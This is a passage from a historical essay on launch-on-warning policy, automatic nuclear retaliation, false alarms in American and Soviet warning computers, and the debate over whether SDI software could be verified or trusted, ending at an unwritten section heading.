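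No document settles how far the United States had moved toward launch on warning by then. Ellis called it an option that the country had and must keep, and the commander of NORAD later gave similar testimony. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer and defense official, saw it as the choice officers were in practice prepared to make, rather than one of several. He told Congress that the forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning", whatever the declared policy was, because the military had little confidence that it could absorb an attack and still retaliate. He described the warning system as fairly tolerant of faults, but not enough to justify such reliance on it. The Defense Department reported that Soviet forces practised launching under tight time limits.

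### Would a person still decide?

Schaefer wrote that launch on warning would leave the decision entirely to machines. That overstates the machines' role in the version she said planners considered most often, in which the president or his deputy could still approve or refuse a launch. But she thought this veto was nearly useless, because neither would have time to make even a technically well-informed decision. York called the person in this position a "preprogrammed President". The phrase fits Garwin's scheme fairly well, since planners would already have decided how to respond, although the president would still judge whether an attack was real.

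Such a machine only recommends, in the sense used earlier, but the president would have little information besides its report, and the plan would offer him one prepared response. William Perry, who had been the Pentagon's head of research, strongly supported military electronics but opposed launch on warning, which he said amounted to "turning over the decision to start World War III". Randall Forsberg, who directed an institute for disarmament studies, predicted in 1981 that nobody would ever build a fully automatic version. She expected instead that the procedures for assessing an attack and responding to it would fit together more and more smoothly, until a launch under attack became possible in some circumstances. If she was right, people would hand over the decision gradually rather than on a single day.

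A president might also refuse to act on sensor reports. The science writer Nigel Calder thought that even overwhelming electronic evidence might not persuade the president to fire until warheads had begun to explode. Schaefer called this human wisdom, but it would defeat the purpose of launch on warning. A planner who wanted the threat to be certain would have a reason to remove the person from the decision even if there were plenty of time.

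### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, had taken that reasoning to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His Doomsday Machine was an imaginary device that could destroy all human life. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American territory, a computer connected to sensors throughout the country would set it off without a human order, and nobody could stop it.

The machine makes the threat of retaliation credible. Suppose that country A threatens to destroy country B if B attacks. Once the attack has happened, retaliation will not bring A's cities back and may provoke further strikes, so B might gamble that A's leaders will hold back. If a machine retaliates automatically, A's leaders can no longer make that choice. B must know about the machine for it to deter an attack.

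Kahn wrote that a good deterrent should be frightening, certain to act, persuasive to the enemy, cheap, hard to set off by accident and controllable. He thought a Doomsday Machine might do well on nearly all of these but would fail badly on control. He rejected it even assuming it made war less likely, because a single failure would kill everyone and no one could intervene. If deterrence fails with probability *p* and the failure kills *D* people, the expected loss is *pD*. Making the threat more terrible and more automatic may reduce *p* but raises *D* to its maximum, so a planner who looks only at *p* will keep choosing the more dangerous machine.

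Kahn used the Doomsday Machine to argue against people who judged a deterrent only by how well it deterred. His argument is close to Wiener's problem of the war game that does not count lost cities, although Kahn was concerned with strategy rather than learning machines. Launch on warning would kill fewer people than a Doomsday Machine and would normally leave someone able to refuse to launch. But it makes retaliation more certain in the same way, by giving leaders less opportunity to reconsider.

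### Perimeter

The Soviet Perimeter system of the 1980s came closer to automatic retaliation than anything the United States is known to have built. It was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union could still retaliate if a surprise attack on Moscow killed the people authorized to order a response. It is usually described as working in five steps.

1. In a crisis, the leadership activated the system. It did not stand ready to launch in normal times.
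2. Sensors looked for signs that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked whether it still had contact with the leadership. If it did, the decision stayed with the leaders.
4. If the sensors had detected explosions and contact was lost, authority to launch passed to duty officers in a protected bunker.
5. The officers could then fire command rockets. These carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over the country.

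Perimeter was not an autonomous decision system, because its fourth step passed the decision down to officers in a bunker, whom an attack would probably have cut off from everyone else. If equipment had replaced the officers, the system would have been autonomous, and the Soviet Union would have had something like Kahn's machine with ordinary missiles. The Russian documents that could show what Perimeter's designers considered and rejected remain closed.

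Carter mentioned an American idea similar to the command rockets, in which the president would read his order into a tape recorder and a rocket would lift the recorder high enough for its signal to reach the forces. To prepare for the loss of Washington, however, the United States relied mainly on people in the air. From 1961 the Strategic Air Command kept at least one command aircraft flying at all times, with a general on board. The general did not need a machine to infer from silence that the country's leaders were dead.

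Perimeter was a poor Doomsday Machine in Kahn's sense, because the Soviet Union kept it secret from the people it would have had to deter. Still, a partly automatic system like it could have made a mistaken launch less likely in the first minutes of a crisis. A leader who expects to lose everything if he waits is under pressure to launch on a doubtful warning. If he trusts the system to retaliate after his death, he can wait to see whether the warning is real. But the system created a new risk later in the crisis, because a broken communications link might look like the death of the leadership. The officers would then have to judge the situation with very little information. Perimeter also required signs of nuclear explosions, which reduced this risk, much as a second kind of sensor did in the American warning system.

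### *Johnson v. Weinberger*

Clifford Johnson, a Londoner who managed computers at Stanford University, tried to have launch on warning declared unlawful. He decided to act when the United States deployed cruise missiles in his home town. On 29 February 1984, with the advice and endorsement of CPSR, he filed without a lawyer a complaint against Weinberger. The text survives in Moore and Horning (1985), an issue of an electronic newsletter on the risks of computers.

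Johnson defined a launch-on-warning capability as any set of procedures under which retaliatory nuclear missiles that cannot be recalled may be launched on an electronic warning, before anyone has conclusively confirmed that hostilities have begun. He argued that the response time was too short for the president or his agents to exercise competent judgment, which made the capability "essentially autonomous", and that computer error created a substantial probability of accidental nuclear war. He also argued that the government, by setting up this capability in peacetime, had surrendered Congress's power to declare war and the president's power to command the armed forces, both of which the US Constitution assigns to people. A second count relied on the United Nations Charter, which requires members to settle disputes peacefully.

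The definition covers both fully automatic procedures and those in which a person gives the final order. Johnson therefore had to show that people would not have time to make a real decision, so the case depended on how much time a warning would give them.

The district court dismissed the complaint in July 1984, and three judges heard Johnson's appeal in San Francisco a year later. *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's transcript of the hearing, shows the judges testing the limits of his theory. His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, conceded that the theory would no longer apply if a war had already begun. She also accepted that approval by Congress would answer the first constitutional objection, but said it would not answer the second because the president would still have handed his discretion to a computer.

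The judges asked whether she also objected to missile defenses. She did not, because Johnson was concerned with missiles meant to kill people, not with interceptors. The same distinction came up that August at a meeting of the SDI computing panel. Jim Horning, a computer scientist attending as a guest, recorded an argument that a defense system that went wrong could at worst shoot down a rocket or satellite that posed no threat. That argument would not have covered one version of the plan, which included nuclear weapons. Horning also recorded the view that a real battle would last only a few minutes, leaving a president little time to approve each step of the defense.

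John Penrose, the government's lawyer, argued that military and diplomatic matters such as launch on warning were "political questions", which the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. He didn't defend launch on warning as a policy. When he suggested that a nuclear launch might count as limited military action because it would be limited in time, a judge replied that "It would be very limited in time for everyone." Penrose also said that if Congress had paid for the capability, it had approved it. A judge answered that appropriating money was not approval.

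One of the judges then put Johnson's theory more clearly than either lawyer had. If the system could act without any decision by a leader, the decision to install it was already a decision to fight a nuclear war under certain conditions. The president would in effect have declared war in advance. The argument is strong if the system is fully automatic, but it weakens as the president keeps more real judgment.

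In another exchange, which favoured the government, a judge asked Penrose to imagine hostile bombers flying over American soil in about 1940. The judge asked whether the president had to wait until the bombs fell and Congress had met before ordering fighters into the air, or even striking the airfield the bombers had come from. Penrose said no. The example makes it hard to argue that a president must always wait for the first explosion. But in it, people have identified real aircraft, while Johnson feared that a computer would report missiles that did not exist. The judge was inclined to accept that part of the complaint at face value, and said that the United States might start a war by responding to an attack that had never happened.

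The court never decided whether Johnson was right. In November 1985 it upheld the dismissal because there was no evidence that the government had officially adopted such a policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985). Federal courts cannot give advisory opinions on whether such a policy would be lawful if adopted. When a judge pressed Brisson on this point at the hearing, she repeated that the policy was openly threatened and certainly possible. The ambiguity that Ellis valued as a deterrent therefore also helped keep the policy out of court.

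Johnson sued again, alleging that the defense secretary was already operating a launch-on-warning capability. According to Borning's 1987 account of the suit, Johnson argued that presidential powers had passed to subordinates because the president would have no time to decide. This was a more plausible description of a system that still had officers at every stage.

Some software engineers expected machines to get this authority whatever the courts or the critics did. Martin Moore, an analyst at the electronics company RCA, predicted in the same newsletter that some system would sooner or later have life-and-death power over the whole planet. He thought his profession should therefore learn to make such systems reliable, and that if the best people refused to work on them, less able people would do the work. Johnson's complaint implied that reliability would not be enough, since even a computer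 that never made an error would have taken a decision that belonged to Congress or the president.

### Commitments to human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, and not artificial intelligence, should control that decision. These are political commitments, and outsiders cannot inspect the command systems they cover. Both rule out a Doomsday Machine, and the 2022 promise also covers the warning data that York's preprogrammed president would have had to rely on. Neither sets a minimum time for the decision, so a country could keep both commitments and still give its president only five minutes to decide.

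## False alarms in nuclear warning computers

A president with only minutes to decide has to trust that the warning is true. Between 1960 and 1983, American and Soviet warning computers reported several attacks that were not happening. Each time, people recognized the mistake before anyone fired a missile. Critics doubted that people would always do so in time during a crisis.

Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences that officers held over doubtful signals between January 1979 and June 1980, or nearly seven a day. Officers held another 147, about two a week, over detections that might have threatened North America.

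Four alarms in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference, the next level up. In October 1979 a radar picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and the system reported a missile launch and a point of impact. Colonel William Odom, an aide to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the phone call at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he told Brzezinski that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands during training. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) reported that the projected track of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had detected a real object in both cases, but the other two alarms,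 in November 1979 and June 1980, came from inside the computer system.

### The moon over Thule, October 1960

The first BMEWS radar, at Thule in Greenland, began operating on 30 September 1960. Five days later the moon rose in front of it. The radar sent out two fan-shaped beams, one above the other, so that computers could estimate a missile's path from the points where it crossed them. When the moon entered the lower fan, the display at NORAD went to alarm level five, the highest. The moon entered the upper fan 20 minutes later.

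A radar measures distance by timing an echo. An echo from 3,000 miles away, about the limit of the Thule radar's range, returns in roughly 0.03 seconds, while one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent many more pulses. If the equipment matches each echo to a recent pulse, it will place the moon at the distance of a missile. Older radars rarely had this problem because they were too weak. The Pentagon's research directorate, DDR&E (1961), noted that only a few years earlier people had considered any radar echo from the moon remarkable.

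The computers never predicted where the supposed missiles would land, so officers at NORAD and the Strategic Air Command treated the alarm as false. Engineers then added a filter that kept the moon's echoes out of the computer. This account comes from two official histories, *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* (by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues) and the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. Neither gives the length of the alert.

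In the best-known version, given by Borning, the system indicated a massive attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gave the same figure, but it appears in neither official history. Borning's sources included a 1962 book for general readers, so the story was probably circulating early. The figure may be someone's interpretation of alarm level five, but there is no good evidence that a computer ever displayed it. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* credits a senior officer who called off the alert on learning that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. That may have reassured people, but the official histories attribute the decision to the missing impact points.

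Electrical interference from passing vehicles and maintenance equipment caused more false alarms. Engineers reduced the interference by fitting suppressors and moving the equipment into screened rooms. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms at Thule and at the second site, in Alaska, until a modification in July 1961 excluded them. The engineers dealt with each cause quickly, but only after it had triggered an alarm. Brian Cantwell Smith later cited the moonrise alarm in his argument about the limits of proving programs correct.

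### Test data on the live displays, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. NORAD had been testing software on the computers that also handled real warnings, and data from a simulated attack had reached the live displays.

The Pentagon told reporters that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and Borning also blamed an operator. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) show that the cause was less certain. General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote the following March that he did not know whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. NORAD could not reproduce the failure.

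Ten fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, a 1981 article by Phillips, adds that the crews of about 1,000 missile silos went on alert. The sensors themselves detected no missiles, and the alert ended after six minutes. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had seen a "very high probability" that the warning was false.

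They also told him that NORAD had recommended a separate computer for testing but was turned down for lack of money. After the alarm, the Pentagon provided the money. Approvals for an off-site test centre, which would normally have taken 12 to 18 months, took less than two, and the centre began operating in September 1980. Congress's auditors, the GAO, concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* that the centre would prevent errors of this kind.

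Another story often told about that day may describe a different false alarm. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, then on the National Security Council staff, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. He had not woken his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, and both the National Security Archive and UPI (2019) give that date. The Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates the calls to 3 June 1980. The hour of the calls and the figure of 2,200 give June some support, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the faulty chip produced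 false numbers by turning zeros into twos.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to President Carter on 14 November that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply needlessly insulting. He told his superiors that such alarms were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

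### The failed chip, June 1980

NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. Each test message had the same form as a real attack message, with zeros for the number of missiles, so one wrong digit could turn a test into a report of an attack.

A 46-cent chip in the machine that assembled these messages failed and began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random, so that 000 might become 002 or 200. The sensors and the computers that analysed their data were working normally.

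NORAD also sent the messages without any of the standard checks for errors. In a simple check, the sender adds up the digits and includes the total. If 000 arrives as 200 with a total of 0, the receiving computer can detect the change and reject the message. This doesn't catch an error made before the sender calculates the total, since 200 would then go out with a total of 2. A good design also has to compare the outgoing message with the data that went into it.

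At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but the duty controller sent bomber crews, about 100 according to Borning, to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared and then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display then showed submarine missiles.

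The officers had reason to doubt the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Borning wrote that the alert ended after three minutes and 12 seconds, but some of the preparations continued. The Pentagon's duty officer had called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Calling it also set off the standard precautions, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off from Hawaii after NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat, and it stayed up for several hours.

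NORAD left its equipment in the same configuration to see whether the error would recur. It did on the afternoon of 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again. Phillips counted this as another threat assessment conference, for a total of five, while Hart and Goldwater counted four. The senators' count is probably right, because a White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), placed the alarm below that level.

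NORAD switched to a backup computer, added error checks and redesigned the test messages so that they no longer mentioned missiles. It also installed a display so that its officers could see what it was sending to the other posts, which they could not do before. Investigators were fairly sure that they had found the faulty chip, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in July that they could not make it fail again. Some repairs took much longer. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that the central command post would not have an uninterruptible power supply until November 1985.

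### A Soviet satellite alarm, September 1983

A serious Soviet false alarm had already happened when Borning looked for one, but it became widely known only in the 1990s, mainly through the recollections of the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, and his former commander. Its details therefore depend more on memory than those of the American cases.

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Relations with the United States were very bad, and Soviet intelligence already had a program, called RYaN, to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from a new system of warning satellites. His display reported one missile launched from the United States, and then four more. The computer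 gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

Petrov had a few minutes to advise his superiors, and he told them the alarm was false. He later said he had not been certain. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, and he did not fully trust the new system. Operators who studied the satellite images could not see a missile. Ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, found nothing.

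The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle that made it look like a rocket's flame. The Soviet military reportedly revised the software and began comparing the data with data from another satellite.

Petrov's judgment was correct, but his main reason for it was risky because it would have applied equally to a real attack by five missiles. He also said that other duty officers lacked his engineering background and might simply have passed the warning on. If he was right, the quality of the advice that night depended partly on who was on shift. But Petrov had no power to launch missiles, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had told them the attack was real.

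### The same alarm in a crisis

Borning did not think the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 had come close to starting a war. They happened in relatively calm times, when officers were ready to suspect the computer and had time to check. He argued that officers would be less ready to dismiss a warning in a crisis.

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much difference this could make. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. If the system always detects a real attack, then:

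chance that an alarm is real = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose that on an ordinary day the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 500. An alarm then means about a 0.5% chance of attack, and an officer who assumes it is false will almost always be right. In a severe crisis, suppose the daily chance of attack rises to 1 in 100. The same alarm now means an 83% chance of attack, even though the equipment has not changed. An officer who believed the alarm would be reasoning correctly from what he knew, but if it was false, his reasoning would still lead him towards disaster.

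These numbers are invented, and the results are sensitive to them. If a crisis also made false alarms ten times more common, perhaps because tired officers made more mistakes, the 83% would fall to 34%. A false alarm also has to come during a crisis, and at a rate of 1 in 500 a day, the chance of one in a two-week crisis is less than 3%.

Borning was also worried about tight coupling, a link between systems so direct that a fault or alert in one quickly changes the other. In June 1980 a single faulty chip set off military preparations from Nebraska to Hawaii. Soviet officers might have noticed and put their own forces on alert, which American sensors might then have detected. The mobilizations of 1914 had reinforced one another similarly. When reporters asked Assistant Defense Secretary Thomas Ross about the danger of a chain reaction, he answered, "I'm going to duck that question." The Pentagon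 said it had seen no Soviet reaction in June 1980.

Several mistakes can also coincide. Borning took an example from the political scientist Paul Bracken. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received four reports:

- Unidentified jets were flying over Turkey. (They were swans.)
- A hundred Soviet fighters were over Syria. (They were escorting the Syrian president.)
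- A British bomber had been shot down over Syria. (It had mechanical trouble.)
- A Soviet fleet was leaving the Black Sea. (It was on a scheduled exercise.)

Each report alone might have caused little concern, but together they looked like the start of a Soviet offensive. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that they might trigger NATO's war plan, which then called for a single massive nuclear strike. Borning thought such combinations of crisis, coincidence, bad design and human error were more dangerous than any single failure.

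Nobody could test how the whole warning system would behave when both sides were on high alert. Engineers can simulate the problems they expect, but Borning argued that complex systems usually fail in unexpected ways that only long use reveals. Revealing them in the warning system would have required many periods of high alert, which would have been dangerous in themselves. Even simple equipment could cause surprises. When the journalist Daniel Ford asked the general in charge of NORAD's combat operations to demonstrate his direct telephone to the Pentagon, nothing happened. The general explained that he had not known he had to dial 0 for the operator.

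### Two sensors with one fault

NORAD protected against false alarms mainly by requiring a second kind of sensor to confirm an attack. Under the same assumptions as before, two fully independent sensors would both give a false alarm on the same day only once in 250,000 days, so an alarm from both would be strong evidence of an attack.

But if one in ten of each sensor's false alarms came from a fault that affects both sensors, such as bad data in a computer that handles both outputs, they would give a false alarm together about once in 5,000 days. That is roughly 50 times as often as if their false alarms were independent. The table shows the chance that an alarm is real.

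| | One sensor | Two independent sensors | Two sensors with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.5% | 71% | 5% |
| Crisis | 83% | 99.96% | 98% |

On an ordinary day, an officer who wrongly believes the sensors are independent will think an attack is more likely than not when the real chance is about one in 20. In a crisis, accounting for the shared fault barely changes the estimate, because the officer already had good reason to expect an attack.

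Few natural events could have caused false readings in both the satellites and the radars. The shared faults arose between the sensors and the command posts' screens. In November 1979, test data entered the system after the sensors, and the screens at three command posts agreed because they all showed the same error. In June 1980, the posts saw different numbers, which helped officers recognise the error. If the faulty chip had sent every post the same number, the officers would have lost that clue, though the sensors would still have shown no attack.

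In November 1961 the Strategic Air Command lost contact with NORAD and Thule at the same moment, as it might have in a Soviet attack. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the supposedly independent lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Bomber crews had started their engines before an aircraft flying near Thule radioed the station there and learned that it had not been attacked.

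Backups do not always solve this problem. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, a fire in a single cable tray disabled many safety systems that were meant to back one another up. The first space shuttle carried four computers running the same program and a fifth running a different one. A repair to an earlier fault had created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would start up out of sync. They did, which delayed the launch. Borning pointed out that this fault existed only because the designers had added the extra computers for safety.

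### How reliable were the people?

Officials responded to the false alarms by saying that people had caught every mistake. Hart and Goldwater wrote that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because officers had corrected the electronics' errors. In a memorandum later quoted by Time, Brown assured Carter that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer data. The Soviet news agency Tass exaggerated when it claimed, as The Press (1980) reported from New Zealand, that the world had been "on the brink of a nuclear war". No officer had recommended a launch, and nobody had brought the president into a conference.

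At least one false alarm also came during a severe crisis. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile launched from Cuba was about to land near Tampa, Florida. The political scientist Scott Sagan later found that a test tape had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon. Nobody retaliated, and officers knew the report was wrong when nothing exploded. This is some evidence against Borning's view that a crisis would make people believe the machine, although officers can stay calm much more easily about one reported missile than about 2,200.

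People caught all five serious false alarms described above, in 1960, 1979, 1980 (twice) and 1983, but this record is weaker evidence of their reliability than it seems. If they had a 10% chance of missing each one, they would still catch all five about 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>). The record is therefore compatible with an unacceptable failure rate. It is also biased toward cases that ended well, because few people would have survived a full nuclear war to compile a list of false alarms. However, a missed false alarm would not necessarily have caused a war, because several more people would still have had to make the same mistake.

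Sagan thought that officials had learned too little from these alarms. Blaming a cheap chip or a careless operator let them avoid asking why the system was so easy to disrupt. He also noted that a Soviet missile test at the same moment could have made the officers much more nervous.

Hart and Goldwater warned that officers might dismiss a real attack if it followed a burst of false data. They found "an air of confusion" among the command posts even after everyone had agreed that the data were wrong. Training people to be more sceptical makes them less likely to act on a false alarm but more likely to dismiss a real attack.

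People can also misread a computer that is working correctly. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship's Aegis computer system, which tracks aircraft and directs missiles, recorded the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. But members of the crew told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The airliner did not answer radio warnings. About seven minutes after it took off, Rogers fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

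The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. The crew had expected an air attack, and once someone called the aircraft an F-14, they interpreted later information to fit that identification. The equipment also contributed. An operator had probably picked up a military signal from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and the ship's large displays did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from smaller screens and work out whether the aircraft was climbing.

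Unlike Rogers, the officers in the nuclear warning system could compare information from several command posts, and none of them could order a launch alone. But a second opinion has to arrive in time to help. The frigate USS *Sides* was tracking the same airliner with less advanced equipment, and her captain, David Carlson, later wrote that he had judged it not to be a threat. He realised what the *Vincennes* was about to do too late to intervene.

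## Why a correct program can still fail: the dispute over missile-defense software

The computer on the *Vincennes* worked, but the crew misread it. The Strategic Defense Initiative would have left a crew much less to do. The system would have had only a few minutes to hit Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning, and its software would have had to work the first time it was used in a war. In 1985 computer scientists began to argue in public about whether anyone could write such software, and how they would know if they had.

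One proposed way to know whether the software would work was program verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification (the written statement of what it must do). The Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on the technique in the previous ten years. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a Budapest symposium on unintentional nuclear war, that people should not feel safer even if programmers proved every launch-on-warning program correct.

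### What a proof of correctness proves

A specification describes a result, and a program gives the steps for reaching it. In Smith's example of a milk round, the specification is to make one delivery at each store while driving the shortest possible distance. The program is to drive four blocks north, turn right, stop at the grocery store on the corner, and so on. A proof of correctness shows only that any machine that follows the steps will produce the result described, so a program can be proved correct even if nobody wanted that result.

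Suppose that someone needs a program to factor a number *C*. The specification asks for two numbers *A* and *B* such that:

*A* × *B* = *C*

The programmer writes the program, proves that it meets the specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14, which also meets the specification. The programmer adds a rule that neither number may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 would rule out that answer, but then no program could meet the specification when *C* is a prime number such as 7. Each proof can be sound while the specification fails to capture what the programmer wants, which is the problem Wiener saw in the bottle factory.

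Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" for computer scientists to call such a proof a proof of correctness. He preferred "relative consistency", because the proof shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. If they disagree, the mistake may as easily be in the specification as in the program. Specifications are long and complicated too, and programmers usually have to adjust both until they match.

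### Program, model and world

Before they write either description, designers form a model of the part of the world the computer will deal with. Some traffic lights, for example, change when a metal detector under the road senses a car. The designers' model of traffic includes the metal in a car and the time a car needs to cross the junction. A bicycle often contains too little iron to trigger the detector, and Smith once saw a tractor only halfway across when the cross traffic got a green light. He did not blame the designers for leaving things out, because a model that left nothing out would be useless.

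He drew a diagram with the program on the left, the model in the middle and the world on the right. Verification depends on a precise mathematical theory of how the program relates to the model, but mathematicians have no such theory of how the model relates to the world. Because computers land real aircraft and control real missiles, a mistake in how the model represents the world can do as much harm as a mistake in the program.

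The moonrise alarm at Thule came from a mistake in the specification. Suppose, to simplify, that the specification required the program to measure the time between each echo and the last pulse, then report an object at the matching distance. A program could do exactly that, and a mathematician could prove it. It would still have reported the moon as a missile, because the specification is based on the false assumption that every echo comes from the last pulse. Checking the program against the specification cannot reveal this error, because both contain the same assumption.

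Verification can still help indirectly. Smith pointed out that it forces designers to set out their model in full, and that they often find bugs while constructing the proof. An engineer who had to write down which pulse each echo belonged to might have thought of the moon, but the proof would have succeeded even if he had not.

Nobody can write down everything they want, however careful they are. Smith imagined a buyer ordering a refrigerator, who might specify a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, a limit of 200 watts and a price, but forget to say that the refrigerator must not weigh a ton or throw things at whoever opens the door. People who read a contract fill such gaps with common sense, which the computers of 1985 did not have.

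He applied the same reasoning to people, who also think in partial models. He argued that if people should be uneasy about a machine deciding within seconds whether to annihilate Europe, they should also be uneasy about a person having to decide in the same few seconds. He suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

Like Borning, Smith thought that people come to trust software mainly through long use, which SDI could not have without a nuclear war. The usual substitute is simulation, but a simulator is built on a model, so it tests only the left-hand side of Smith's diagram. Suppose a program gets through 3,000 simulated battles without a serious failure. A statistician can then be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 battles (0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.05), but only for battles like those in the simulator. If the enemy uses a decoy that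 the simulator's designers never imagined, the 3,000 successes are very little evidence of what the program will do.

For SDI, even a proof that the program was correct was out of reach. According to Smith, researchers could prove programs of up to several hundred lines, while the 1984 government study he cited estimated that SDI would need at least 10 million. If the limit was 500 lines, the SDI program would have been 20,000 times too long. Smith warned that length is a poor measure of complexity. He compared the difference between the small programs and SDI to the difference between settling a quarrel between two people and settling the politics of the Middle East.

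### Parnas resigns

David Parnas resigned from SDI's computing panel on 28 June 1985. He sent eight short essays with his letter and later published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas 1985). He was hard to dismiss as an opponent of the military because he had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, had advised many defense projects and had no objection to weapons research in general.

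Parnas judged SDI by President Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". A country that meant to stop relying on retaliation would need extremely high confidence in its defense. Parnas argued that nobody could ever have that confidence in the battle-management software, which would track the missiles, choose the targets and direct the weapons.

His first reason was that the programmers would not know the targets' characteristics. Software that aims weapons relies on assumptions about its targets, which determine how often it samples the sensor data and how it filters out noise. Soviet engineers would design both the warheads and the decoys to make the software's model, in Smith's sense, wrong, and could change some of their characteristics on the day of the battle.

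The programmers also would not know what equipment would still work, because the attack would destroy some of the sensors, computers and communication links. Parnas had seen programs cope well with broken equipment only when engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. SDI met none of these conditions.

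The system also could not be tested realistically before it was needed. Parnas knew of no large software system that had gone into service without such tests. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software required extensive testing on the ground and then in flight, and bugs still appeared in combat. Programmers fixed those bugs on the spot. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. But a nuclear war would be over before programmers could find the fault.

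He also explained why software surprises its makers more often than bridges or amplifiers do. With these, a small change in input causes a small change in output, so an engineer who has tested a few loads can trust the results for loads in between. A program may behave entirely differently when a single condition changes. Thirty independent yes-or-no conditions give 2<sup>30</sup> combinations, more than a billion, and a program that works for one may fail for another. Computer hardware also has a vast number of states, but manufacturers build it from many copies of small circuits, which they can test completely.

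In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked Parnas to rebuild one of the Navy's real-time programs using techniques that academics recommended, such as writing complete requirements first and dividing the program into self-contained modules. They expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still running in 1985. By then, it had shown that the techniques reduced errors but did not eliminate them. The techniques also worked best for people who had built a similar system before, and nobody had built anything similar to SDI. Parnas wrote that he could not build the SDI software even with all the resources he wanted.

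That December, Lin (1985) put the conclusion more cautiously in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, a *Scientific American* article, writing that developing reliable software for such a defense "may be impossible".

### Artificial intelligence and automatic programming

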